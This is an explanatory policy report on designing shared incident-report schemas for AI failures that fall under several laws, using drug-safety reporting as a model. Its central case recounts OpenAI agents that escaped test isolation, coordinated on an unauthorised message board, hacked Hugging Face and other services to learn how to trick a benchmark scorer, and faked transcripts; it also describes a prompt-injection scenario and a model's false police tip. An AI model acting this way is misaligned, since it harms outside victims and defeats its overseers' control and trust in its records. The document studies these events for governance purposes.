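# Shared reporting schemas for AI incidents that several authorities must hear about

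## What an incident report is for, and why one event produces several

An AI incident report is an account of an event in which an AI system did harm, or nearly did, sent by someone with knowledge of the event to a body able to act on it. Airlines, hospitals, drug companies and nuclear plants have filed similar reports for decades, but for AI the practice is new and patchy. The European Union's 2024 AI Act requires providers of some AI systems to report serious incidents. California has a narrower law for developers of the most capable models, and New York follows in 2027. *Explainer-Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) found no single US federal law on the matter. A federal process may be coming. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how a new White House task force told developers in October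 to disclose incidents immediately and assigned a senior defence official to work out how.

One event can fall under several of these rules, and also under older rules on data protection, product safety and computer security. Each rule has its own definition, form and deadline. Five agencies can therefore end up with five partial accounts and no easy way to tell whether they describe one event or several. Drug regulators faced a similar problem long ago and settled on a common report format, so drug safety is an obvious place to look for a model.

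### The basic terms

An invented case helps to define the terms. A hospital uses an AI assistant to sort patients' messages by urgency. A software company sells the assistant, which runs on another developer's general-purpose language model. An attacker sends a message containing hidden instructions for the model, a technique called prompt injection. The assistant emails forty patient files to an outside address and puts a man with chest pain at the bottom of the queue. He has a heart attack before anyone reads his message.

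| Term | Meaning | In the hospital case |
|---|---|---|
| Incident | An event in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction led to harm | The man's treatment comes too late |
| Hazard | A condition of the system that can lead to harm in the wrong circumstances | The assistant treats text in a patient's message as a command |
| Near miss | An event that could have caused harm but did not | A nurse spots the misplaced message in time |
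| Regime | One legal or voluntary set of rules on what to report, who reports it, to whom and when | Data protection law, with its 72-hour deadline |
| Schema | The fixed list of fields in a report, with the permitted values and the links between reports | A form with a "type of harm" field and eight possible answers |
| Case report | One structured report about one event | The form that the hospital files |
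| Duplicate | A second report of the same event | The software company's own form about the same man |
| Causality assessment | A judgement of how likely it is that the product caused the harm in one case | A cardiologist's opinion on whether a faster reply would have helped |
| Signal | A pattern in many reports that suggests a new or changed risk and calls for investigation | Nine hospitals report buried chest-pain messages after a model update |
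| Exposure | How much people use the product | The number of messages the assistant sorts in a year |

If the same flaw buries another patient's message next month, that is a new event, a recurrence. A database that files it as a duplicate will not show that the flaw caused a second event.

"Incident" is the most contested word in the table. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the definitions in use. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, counts events that lead directly or indirectly to harm to health, infrastructure, rights, property, communities or the environment. The AI Act's definition of "serious incident" is similar but stricter. For example, a disruption of critical infrastructure must be both serious and irreversible. California's "critical safety incident" includes one case that requires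 no harm, in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring and so raises the risk of catastrophe. Editors of the public AI Incident Database accept both alleged harm and near harm.

These differences affect whether real events count as incidents. According to Hoefer, a model that Anthropic was testing in 2026 filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. The department processed none of them. This would hardly count as an incident under a strict harm-based definition, but Anthropic thought it worth reporting to the government.

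There is a good argument for collecting reports of incidents that cause no harm. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites a hospital study in which fewer than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm and 82% caused none. If AI failures have a similar distribution, a system that accepts only reports of harm will miss most of the available lessons.

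### Different uses, different fields

The simplest use of a report is to raise an alarm. An official who must decide today whether to warn other hospitals needs the product's name, a sentence or two on what happened, whether it is still happening, and a telephone number. Reporting deadlines reflect this urgency. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the AI Act allows two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten after a death, and fifteen otherwise. California allows fifteen days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Few companies will know the cause by then. For severe incidents, Wei and Heim suggest requiring a short first notice that the reporter later amends.

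An investigator has nearly the opposite needs. In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) drew on 23 experts to work out what a report should contain when someone has compromised an AI agent, a system that pursues a goal over many steps with tools such as a web browser. Their list includes the agent's memory and every read or write to it, its permissions and degree of autonomy, the tools it called and the messages it exchanged with other agents. An agent's failure is a sequence of events, perhaps spread over machines whose clocks disagree, whereas an ordinary AI failure may involve only a single input and output. Much of this evidence exists only if someone decided beforehand to keep it. The AI Act's minimum retention period for logs is six months, and Pustozerova and colleagues point out that this may run out before anyone recognises an attack that was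 planted gradually. Even when a report is detailed, current rules do not reliably lead to an independent investigation, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a 2026 analysis from the policy research group GovAI.

Statisticians can do without most of that detail. They need a small number of coded fields that everyone fills in the same way, and they need a figure that no incident report contains, namely exposure. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, explain why. A raw count of reports mixes up how widely people use a system, how often it does harm per use, and how ready people are to report. In rough terms:

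reports = exposure × harm per use × share of harms reported

If use doubles and people become twice as willing to report, the count quadruples while the system stays exactly as dangerous as before.

A single database entry can also stand for many cases. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for cases in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two matching entries for 2024, representing two cases, and twelve for 2025, representing between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. Three of the twelve were composite accounts, one of them based on a company's statement about its users. The count rose sixfold by entries and at least five thousandfold by cases, but neither figure shows whether the risk per conversation increased.

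Regulators also use reports to hold companies responsible, which makes it harder to learn from incidents. Wei and Heim found few systems that manage both, since people who expect a fine do not volunteer their mistakes. American aviation separates the two purposes. Pilots and others send confidential accounts to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs because it has no power to punish them, and the aviation regulator mostly cannot use those accounts for enforcement. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975. A single shared AI form would have to serve both purposes, which is a reason to consider who sees each field as well as which fields to include.

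### How one failure becomes several reports

In the hospital case, the buried message is a product fault, the forty files are a personal data breach, the hidden instructions are a cyber attack, and the model's susceptibility to them is a model-safety problem. The hospital (the "deployer", in regulators' language) may have to file separate reports with a data protection authority and a cyber security agency. The software company may have to report to the authority that supervises its product, and the model developer to the EU's AI Office. The man's family can complain to any of these authorities.

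Specialists have traditionally separated safety work, which protects people from the system, from security work, which protects the system from people. Wei and Heim note that the distinction matters for disclosure, because engineers need to hear about a safety hazard, while publishing a security hole may help the next attacker. But they also note that one event can involve both, as when someone defeats a model's safeguards and property damage follows. Separate treatment has left 22 US federal agencies running at least 45 cyber incident reporting requirements, some of them duplicative. An AI incident has already fallen under separate rules. When OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in 2026, OpenAI notified EU authorities, while California officials judged the event to be below their state's threshold, according to GovAI.

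Even a single regime can receive several accounts of one event when several people saw it, and the additional accounts are often useful. Wei and Heim describe a study of collisions between aircraft and wildlife in which most reports came through one central channel and at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of all the reports, and added information to a further 7% that duplicated other sources. Deleting those duplicates would have lost the added information, so it is better to recognise and merge them.

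In a European poll cited in the same paper, 81% of consumers with a product problem told the retailer or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and 10% told a government agency. If AI incidents followed that pattern, the company selling the hospital's assistant would hear first, and the developer of the underlying model might never hear about the problem.

The same set of reporting rules can require four reports about one event and none about another. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) says a working reporting duty needs a body to report to, an event that triggers the duty, a deadline, and a consequence for failing to report. Of 105 records on serious-incident reporting, 27 were provisions for some kind of report and 78 were confirmed absences. Only three provisions stated both a deadline and a consequence. Several countries use a reporting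 channel from another field, such as financial supervision or cyber security, and keep its original trigger. An AI failure that leaks no personal data, interrupts no service and involves no suspicious payment may therefore trigger no duty to report, however bad its effects.

The case for a common schema rests on the overlap in what reports contain. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026), which proposes tamper-evident logs, starts from the premise that regimes differ in scope, threshold and addressee but all need reliable records of detection, chronology, impact, decisions and remediation. That is plausible but rather general. "Impact" on a data protection form is the number of people whose files leaked, while on a medical device form it is an injury, so the same heading can require different fields.

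### The comparison with drug safety

Medicines reach the market after trials on a limited number of people. Suppose a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 10,000. The chance that a trial of 3,000 people contains no such case is 0.9999 to the power of 3,000, or about 74%. Doctors will probably see the reaction only after approval, in scattered patients in any country where the company sells the drug. Doctors at any one clinic can't see the pattern, so regulators gather "adverse event" reports from companies, clinicians and patients and look at them together.

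*Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025) traces American drug safety reporting to disasters. In 1938, after more than 100 people died after taking Elixir Sulfanilamide, which its maker had sold without safety testing, Congress required evidence of safety before sale. Amendments in 1962 required companies to report adverse reactions. Today manufacturers must report them to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and clinicians and patients may choose to.

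AI is similar in that developers test a model before release, millions of people then use it in ways nobody tested, and knowledge of what goes wrong is scattered. For these reasons, two groups with overlapping membership proposed adverse event reporting for AI in 2025. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, sets out four design questions: which events to report, what information to give about them, who must or may report, and who receives the information. Gailmard and colleagues ask the same four questions and add two, on the reporting timeline and on penalties and protections for those who report.

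Their answers largely agree. Both groups would begin with a narrow set of severe events, since a vague duty to report would make serious reports hard to find among trivial ones, and would review the criteria as evidence comes in. Reporting would be mandatory for developers and voluntary for users. Reports would go to agencies that already have authority in the relevant field. Gailmard and colleagues would extend existing channels where possible, so that a failure in an AI medical device is reported to the FDA, with a cross-reference for any other agency involved. Bommasani and colleagues see it as a major advantage that regulators need not list every danger in advance. They also expect the cost to be modest compared with other kinds of regulation, because a company pays only when something goes wrong.

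The evidence for this comes mostly from other industries. Gailmard and colleagues reviewed 21 studies of American reporting systems, and they concede that it is hard to judge the size of a risk from reports without usage figures, and that people can report only the events they recognise as reportable. Bommasani and colleagues add that compliance can be low even where reporting is compulsory. A system that works in one industry also may not work in another. When the American railway regulator copied aviation's confidential system, only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, according to Wei and Heim.

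AI also differs from drugs in ways that could spoil the comparison. A tablet approved in 1995 contains the same molecule now, so reports from thirty years and many countries can be pooled. Developers replace AI models within months, sometimes under an unchanged product name. Agents are even harder to identify, because they assemble tools, data sources and other agents as they run. Pustozerova and colleagues observe that the conditions behind an incident may never have existed during development or testing. A "product name" field identifies very little in such a case, and pooling reports by product may combine incidents that have little in common.

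A drug also has a stated use and a dose, whereas a language model may draft contracts in one office and sort patients in another, and the responsible regulator changes with the task. In this respect, pesticides, which Wei and Heim use as a comparison, are perhaps closer to AI than medicines are. Pesticides can harm both farm workers and distant consumers, and reports of those harms pass through poison centres, doctors, state governments and several federal agencies. General use also makes exposure hard to measure. Drug regulators can estimate exposure roughly from sales and prescriptions, but Mengesha and colleagues found that for most kinds of AI harm the usage data either do not exist or are not public.

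Some harms have no identifiable victim. If a recruitment model scores thousands of applicants slightly too low, the applicants may never know, and a system that relies on individual reports will receive none. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether harm from one model to many people counts as one incident or many. None of the twenty jurisdictions in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* has a body responsible for assembling the overall picture.

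AI incident reports carry a risk that statistics on drug side effects do not, because an attacker can read the reports and adapt. The experts Pustozerova and colleagues consulted also worried about leaks from the reports and attacks on the reporting system.

Finally, there may be no manufacturer to report an incident. According to an analysis that Wei and Heim cite, 90% of the reports in the FDA's MedWatch database come from device makers who are legally required to file them. But anyone can download an open AI model and run it where its developer can't monitor it. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in June 2026 that publicly available models, running locally, could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. Matias and Zhang call for independent incident reporting that extends beyond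 the few frontier companies, to cases where a duty on the manufacturer would apply to no one.

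## One incident under several laws: OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack. Its test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks in which an agent must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI meant most of the agents to work separately and without the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they instead found ways to message one another, got online, and broke into some of OpenAI's own research systems and into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. No human told them to do this. OpenAI notified the EU, while California officials saw no duty to report.

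### The event and the first accounts of it

Two outside groups also examined what the agents did: METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes a total of six days' work at OpenAI's offices. In a summary of the results, Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board between 7 and 13 July, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Their most common reason was to learn how ExploitGym scores answers, so that they could trick the scorer.

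Those dates depend on how OpenAI defined the incident. Agents had used similar message boards since May, and they kept breaking into OpenAI's systems until 19 July. A form with a single "date of incident" box would not show that the dates depend on OpenAI's definition.

The "model" box would cause trouble too. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. OpenAI now calls it Internal Model 1, while METR and Redwood call it the "highly-persistent internal model". In its first public notice, OpenAI (2026) called it a "pre-release model", and a week later added that it was only a research prototype. Anyone matching reports by product name might count three products. Greenblatt estimates that a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. OpenAI released Sol to the public on 9 July, during the incident.

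Hugging Face was the main victim. Agents ran code on dozens of its servers, took full control of one, and obtained some private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. Agents running on Sol copied private evaluation data into a public dataset. OpenAI also found that its models had used four accounts on four other services. It reported no effect on its own customers' data, and none of the reports of the incident mentions any physical injury.

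On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it and that it had reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The company did not yet know whose agent it was. OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July. Its staff linked the alarm to the attack the next day, and on 21 July OpenAI told Hugging Face and the public. For five days, the only account of the event did not identify the agent's developer, so a database receiving both companies' reports would have had to match them on time, place and technique.

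### The rules side by side

Two articles of the EU's AI Act require incident reports. Article 55 covers the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act calls models "with systemic risk". Article 73 covers "high-risk" systems, meaning AI in sensitive uses such as hiring or medical devices. OpenAI has signed the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary document that developers can follow to show that they comply with the rules for general-purpose models. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, by the legal research group LawAI, analyses what triggers a report under the European rules. LawAI has also examined California's law, SB 53. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) compares the deadlines in American state laws, including New York's RAISE Act.

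| Regime | Trigger | Who reports | To whom | Deadline | Did the July break-in qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55 | A "serious incident": death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; a breach of fundamental-rights law; serious harm to property or the environment | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | The EU's AI Office | "Without undue delay" | Doubtful on the Act's wording; probably yes on the Commission's reading |
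| Code of Practice | The same harms, plus a "serious cybersecurity breach" | Companies that signed the Code | The AI Office | Depends on severity; five days for a cybersecurity breach | Probably yes |
| AI Act, Article 73 | The same harms as Article 55, from a high-risk system | The system's provider | The market surveillance authority where the incident happened | 15 days; ten after a death; two for critical infrastructure | No: a research model under test is not a high-risk system |
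| California, SB 53 | A "critical safety incident", which in most cases requires death or injury | Developers of frontier models | The Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | No, according to state officials |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Essentially California's definition | Large developers of frontier models | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | No: the law starts in 2027, and its definition would probably exclude the event anyway |

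Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, which also starts in 2027 and also allows 72 hours.

If all these laws had applied and each reporting period had started on 20 July, when OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in, New York's report would have been due on 23 July, the Code's on 25 July and California's on 4 August. The periods could arguably have started earlier, because an OpenAI team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. The leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not know about the message board or understand what it meant. If a company "discovers" something when any of its staff see it, all the deadlines passed before the agents reached Hugging Face, although at that stage OpenAI would have had only a near miss to report.

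Another of Hoefer's examples shows why a form needs more than one date. In July a model that Anthropic was testing sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October. Under a rule that counts days from detection, the company's report would be prompt, but the police counted from the event and complained of a delay of about two months.

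### Hugging Face's servers as "property"

Under the text of the AI Act alone, OpenAI had a fair argument for not reporting the incident. Nobody died or fell ill. Hugging Face does not yet count as critical infrastructure under EU law, and no public information suggests a sufficiently serious breach of fundamental rights. The remaining ground for reporting is "serious harm to property". LawAI explains that "property" in the context of AI systems appears to mean physical objects, and the agents damaged none. Copied data and stolen credentials would therefore not count, however much the clean-up cost.

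The gap arose because legislators first wrote the Act for AI systems with a particular purpose, then added rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. The later rules rely on a definition of "serious incident" that nobody adapted to them. It makes sense for a faulty industrial robot but fits poorly when a model breaks into servers.

The European Commission has tried to close the gap by interpretation. Its guidelines treat serious cybersecurity breaches "related to the model or its physical infrastructure" as serious incidents. They include "self-exfiltration", in which a model copies its own parameters out of a secure environment, so the model can evidently be the attacker, although the quoted phrase alone could mean only attacks on a model. The Code of Practice covers attacks by a model more clearly, because it requires signatories to report when their model's involvement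 led, directly or indirectly, to a serious breach.

LawAI finds this reading persuasive, since the duty is meant to tell regulators about dangers they can't see for themselves. The reading also fits how the EU's Court of Justice interprets legislation, which is by purpose and context as well as wording. But neither the guidelines nor the Code binds companies or courts, and neither makes clear when a breach becomes "serious". To answer that, LawAI points to three facts from July: the agents got around controls, there were hundreds of them, and some faked parts of their own transcripts. These facts describe the agents' behaviour but reveal little about the damage to Hugging Face, which a cyber security agency would probably ask about first. A shared form would therefore need separate fields for behaviour and damage.

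### A model that was never on the market

The AI Act applies to models that a company has placed on the EU market, but it is uncertain whether it also covers purely internal models. Internal Model 1, which did most of the hacking, was never for sale. According to LawAI, it could not have triggered the reporting duty by itself.

Sol's involvement probably could make the incident reportable. The Act's definition covers incidents to which a model leads "directly or indirectly", so the model on the market need not be the main cause. If Sol's involvement did make the incident reportable, the "relevant information" that OpenAI had to give the AI Office included what the internal model did. This also depends on timing, because Sol went on sale after the incident had begun but before the agents compromised Hugging Face. Some lawyers think the date matters less than it seems, because a model intended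 for the EU market must comply from the start of its development.

A model that accounted for about 5% of the activity may therefore have brought the whole event under European law. If OpenAI had tested only the internal model that week, Hugging Face could have suffered much the same damage, but the Act, read narrowly, would not have required a report.

OpenAI did report the incident, but Fischer and Presta write that the AI Office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. The office's powers to enforce the rules for these models began only on 2 August, after the break-in, and the unit that evaluates models has 36 staff, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. In late November the Commission was still gathering information. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it wanted to know from OpenAI and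 Anthropic how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments, security and safety practices. The first two questions are basic enough that any initial report should answer them.

### Why California's threshold was not met

SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and loss of control over a model count only if they cause death or bodily injury. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts, but LawAI puts the threshold at 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The July break-in looks like a clear case of loss of control, but it doesn't meet the law's condition for one because nobody was hurt. No public estimate of the damage comes near $1 billion.

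The remaining category, deception of the developer, requires no injury, but the deception must show "materially increased catastrophic risk". The evidence for this is mixed. Agents deliberately faked the output of a command in more than 7% of the transcripts that METR and Redwood examined, and they also tried to alter records after the fact. But the fakes were easy-to-notice tests, and Greenblatt writes that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for the world, which sounds like an admission of increased risk, though a company's lawyers could reasonably argue that it does not establish *catastrophic* risk. LawAI objects that no developer can make that judgement with confidence.

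SB 53 also applies only to "frontier models", which took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. OpenAI describes Internal Model 1 as comparable in scale to Sol, but public information doesn't confirm whether it exceeded that threshold. As training methods become more efficient, models below the threshold will probably become more capable than today's best. A company could then have to report an incident involving an older, weaker model but not one involving its most dangerous model.

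Fischer and Presta note that New York and Illinois use essentially the same definition as California, and that none of the known cases of AI agents breaking out has clearly met it. Shortening the reporting deadline from 15 days to 72 hours doesn't help if an incident falls outside the definition. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by a Washington think tank, finds that American bills similarly reserve "catastrophic" for dozens of deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. European rules cover a wider set of harms.

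### Four items against a full investigation

If the break-in had qualified as a reportable incident in California, OpenAI would have had to give the state four items: the date, the reason the incident qualified, whether it involved internal use of the model, and a "short and plain" description. A sentence such as "Models under internal evaluation gained unauthorised access to another company's servers" might be enough for the description. Updates are optional, and SB 53 gives Cal OES no authority to require a follow-up report or a technical investigation.

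That is enough to raise an alarm but not to learn from the event. According to The Decoder, METR thinks an investigation must establish which models took part, under what conditions, and with which safeguards running. It must also establish how the agents' reasoning changed, whether they tried to deceive people or colluded, and whether they would have done worse in other circumstances. METR also wants investigators to find out whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would work. It accepts that a full inquiry could take weeks or months, and suggests that narrower ones could establish the basic facts sooner.

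OpenAI's own findings suggest that these details matter. Before the incident, its models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so impossible assignments seem to have been part of the cause. OpenAI also found that the instructions and software it uses in the public version of ChatGPT can cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Its monitoring of the models' written reasoning, which was not running on these tests, would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. OpenAI reached these findings in hindsight and was assessing itself, but other developers could still use them. None of them would fit naturally into California's four items.

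The outside investigation by METR and Redwood also left questions open. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts with the models' raw reasoning, and they took no payment. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards, the extent of the security breach and the quality of its planned fixes from the investigation. Nearly all their data came from a single week. They could describe what the agents did in much more detail than any incident form allows, but they could not check whether OpenAI had fixed the problem.

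### RubyGems, and events that OpenAI did not report

Two months before the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of code for the Ruby programming language. The site closed its sign-up page for four days from 12 May while staff deleted over 500 malicious files, according to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* (2026). RubyGems' security team did not know that OpenAI's agents were responsible.

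In September, outside researchers traced the RubyGems attack to OpenAI's agents. *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* (Willison, 2026) describes their evidence. Many of the packages had "oai" in a name or email address, the code looked machine-written, and the files the agents fetched resembled those in an earlier case that OpenAI had acknowledged. Some packages tried to steal users' access keys, though it isn't clear whether they succeeded. The researchers counted 2,000 packages, and *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before the Hugging Face hack* (Constantin, 2026) repeats that figure, but other accounts report hundreds.

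OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used the site, but said they had done so for harmless tasks and to collect public information. It could not confirm that they had tried to exploit security flaws. On 18 September, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* quoted a Commission spokesperson as saying that the AI Office knew of the case and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal incident report.

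It is unclear whether a report was due. An attack that closes a service to new users for four days is arguably as much a "cybersecurity breach" as one that copies data from servers. But if the agents were only fetching public documents, a company can argue that the breach was not serious, and under present rules the company makes that judgement first. Willison sees two explanations for OpenAI's long silence towards RubyGems, both bad. Either OpenAI could not find the attack in its own logs, or it knew about the attack and chose not to say. Better detection would help in the first case, but only a clear duty to report, backed by a penalty, would help in the second.

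The earlier case that helped the researchers is even harder to classify. OpenAI's agents had taken over a disused German wiki and used it to leave one another messages. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that the Code of Practice has deadlines for security breaches and for serious harm, and that the wiki incident fits neither category cleanly. Press accounts conflict over whether OpenAI reported it. Euractiv wrote that it had not. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* cites a Commission spokesperson who confirmed that it had but would not say when.

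In June an OpenAI agent also breached an Australian government portal for health statistics. Fischer and Presta write that OpenAI waited a month to tell the government and then emailed a general public inbox. OpenAI has since apologised. LawAI adds that the company has not said whether it informed the AI Office. Part of the problem was routing, since even a company that decides to report needs to know which office should receive the message.

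### Widening the trigger

The first two of the seven recommendations in GovAI's September brief would extend reporting duties to near misses and to incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. LawAI proposes amending SB 53 so that, whether or not anyone is hurt, a developer would have to report whenever someone gains access to unreleased model weights, a model gets around its developer's controls, a model carries out a cyber attack on its own, or critical infrastructure suffers damage. Within certain categories of risk, the developer would also have to report serious harm to which a model materially contributes. The duty would attach to the developer, so it would no longer depend on whether a particular model meets the computing threshold.

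Engineers can observe these triggers directly, which makes them much easier to apply than "materially increased catastrophic risk". They would clearly cover the attack on Hugging Face and probably the one on RubyGems. They would also cover the forbidden internet access that OpenAI's team noticed in late May. With a 15-day deadline, Cal OES would have heard about that access by mid-June, nearly a month before the agents reached Hugging Face. It's less clear that the report would have prevented anything, since OpenAI's own managers did not see what the early signs meant and a state office with less information might not have done better.

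The obvious drawback is the volume of reports. OpenAI's review found rising rates of attempts to probe the limits of the test environment during one training run. If every successful attempt counts as a "circumvention" of controls, a single week of testing could produce hundreds of reports, and an authority with a few dozen specialists would struggle to read them. It would help to count one episode as one report, however many agents take part, and to use a short form for near misses and a longer one for harm. LawAI would also widen reporting with a catch-all for anything the developer thinks bears materially on public safety, public health or national security. That could cover something like the German wiki, but it relies on the developer's candour.

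California's Executive Order N-9-26 directs the state's Government Operations Agency to recommend changes to the law, including a definition that covers loss-of-control events like the one in July. The order does not itself amend the law, and on 30 November Fischer and Presta still described the existing definition as narrow. LawAI also proposes letting Cal OES add new categories by regulation. The legislature would then not have to revisit the law after every unforeseen kind of incident, but developers would have a less settled rule.

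### Finding out what happened

GovAI also asks for independent investigations of sufficiently serious events and for rules on what data developers must keep. LawAI's proposal would let Cal OES compel records and testimony, examine the systems with outside experts, and publish its findings. Developers would have to preserve evidence for five years.

The July investigation supports this, because METR and Redwood could look only at what OpenAI agreed to show them, and a company with something worse to hide might have agreed to less. But compulsory investigations are slow, require access to commercially sensitive systems, and give companies a reason to write less down. Hoefer observes that a plaintiff or prosecutor can learn from a candid report what the company knew and when. GovAI proposes piloting safe harbours, which shield those who report early from some penalties. A regulator would then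 have to promise leniency for the report while keeping the power to investigate the underlying events, and companies may not trust that promise until they have seen the regulator keep it.

More reliable attribution of agents, which GovAI also recommends, would have helped both victims. Hugging Face did not know for five days whose agent had attacked it, and RubyGems did not know for four months. With a technical marker linking an agent to its operator, a victim's report could reach the right developer within hours. But an agent that has escaped its test environment might not carry the marker, and someone running an open model could remove it. A field for the suspected developer therefore has to accept "unknown" and let someone fill in the name later.

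LawAI's final recommendation is that developers plan how to fix failures, that someone check whether they do, and that other companies learn the lessons. SB 53 lets Cal OES pass reports to the federal government and some state bodies, but not to other developers exposed to the same weakness. LawAI would allow confidential warnings to those developers and replace the present summaries of internal risk with quarterly risk reports. It notes that a company can currently limit what the state learns by assessing its own risks less thoroughly. A regular report would be harder to avoid, but would take more work to prepare and read.

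### The federal process and common standards

The White House task force's demand for immediate disclosure has not yet become a legal duty. In November the reporting process was still with the defence official responsible for designing it. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had already published voluntary practices in October. The agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's limits or oversight, even if nobody outside the company is affected. They define near misses separately, and companies can report both to them. According to Hoefer, the agencies also ask for tamper-resistant logs, analysis of root causes, and stronger controls before a system resumes work. Several of GovAI's recommendations are therefore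 already federal advice, though companies don't have to follow it.

This definition fits the July event well. Hoefer explains that a cyber incident targets a computer system or its information, whereas in a control incident the AI system is the source of the trouble. Hugging Face had a cyber incident and OpenAI had a control incident, on the same days and through the same agents. The guidance excludes cases in which an attacker's prompt injection is the primary cause, so it would not cover the hospital assistant in the invented case, even though the patient's treatment would be just as late. A shared schema would need to record the source and the target separately, without making a report depend on either.

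If all these plans succeed, a repeat of the July break-in could involve the AI Office, three American states, the White House task force and three federal agencies, as well as the companies under attack. Some of these authorities could share the reports they receive. The AI Act allows European regulators to share incident information with American ones, so a report that OpenAI sends to the AI Office might reach regulators in Washington. But sharing works poorly if the forms define "incident" and "discovery" differently or use different names for the same model.

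LawAI notes that OpenAI has called for common global standards for incident reporting. In September, Gizmodo reported, the company said it was "past time" to define when and how developers share such incidents. Soon afterwards it published an internal framework for faster reporting. OpenAI has an interest in replacing a collection of state laws with one predictable rule, and standards written by developers may leave out what they would rather not report. But developers know best which records exist, so it would make sense to let them help design the schema's fields while legislators decide which events are reportable.

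OpenAI has also asked Congress for binding national rules, including incident reporting for the most advanced systems, according to The Star's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). Congress had not enacted them by the end of November, when Fischer and Presta found no federal law that clearly requires companies to report such breakouts. The administration's legislative plan, which CSIS describes, would override state AI laws that the administration considers cumbersome. A single national reporting duty would reduce the number of forms, but it would not cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face if Congress copied the definition that California, New York and Illinois now share.

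## The drug safety report as a shared data standard

Drug companies and regulators have had a common international report format, E2B, since July 1997. It comes from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), in which regulators and the pharmaceutical industry agree on technical rules. The third and current revision, E2B(R3), defines every field in an "individual case safety report", the drug-safety term for a case report. ICH's *Implementation Guide for Electronic Transmission of Individual Case Safety Reports (ICSRs)* (2016), a manual mainly for people who build and run reporting software, sets out the fields and the rules for filling them in.

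An invented case shows how the format works. On 3 March a pharmacist in Lyon phones a drug company about a 71-year-old woman. After starting the company's blood pressure tablets, she felt queasy for two days, then fainted and spent a night in hospital. She also takes a sleeping pill.

### The minimum for a valid report

The company can file a report once it has an identifiable patient, an identifiable reporter, a suspected reaction and a suspect drug. A patient's initials, age or sex is enough to make them identifiable, as is a reporter's initials, address or profession. The patient and the reporter can be the same person. A valid report can therefore contain little more than "a pharmacist says that a woman fainted after taking this tablet". These minimal requirements allow companies to report a possible problem early, when little is known about it, but they also allow reports that nobody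 can investigate.

ICH expects most reports to leave some fields empty, and for certain fields it asks for the reason. A sender can mark a field as unknown, not applicable, not asked, "asked but unknown", or "masked", which means that the sender has the information but is withholding it. In July, Hugging Face could have marked its attacker's developer as "asked but unknown" to show that it wasn't withholding the information. But ICH warns that the masked code reveals that the information exists, which can itself breach confidentiality.

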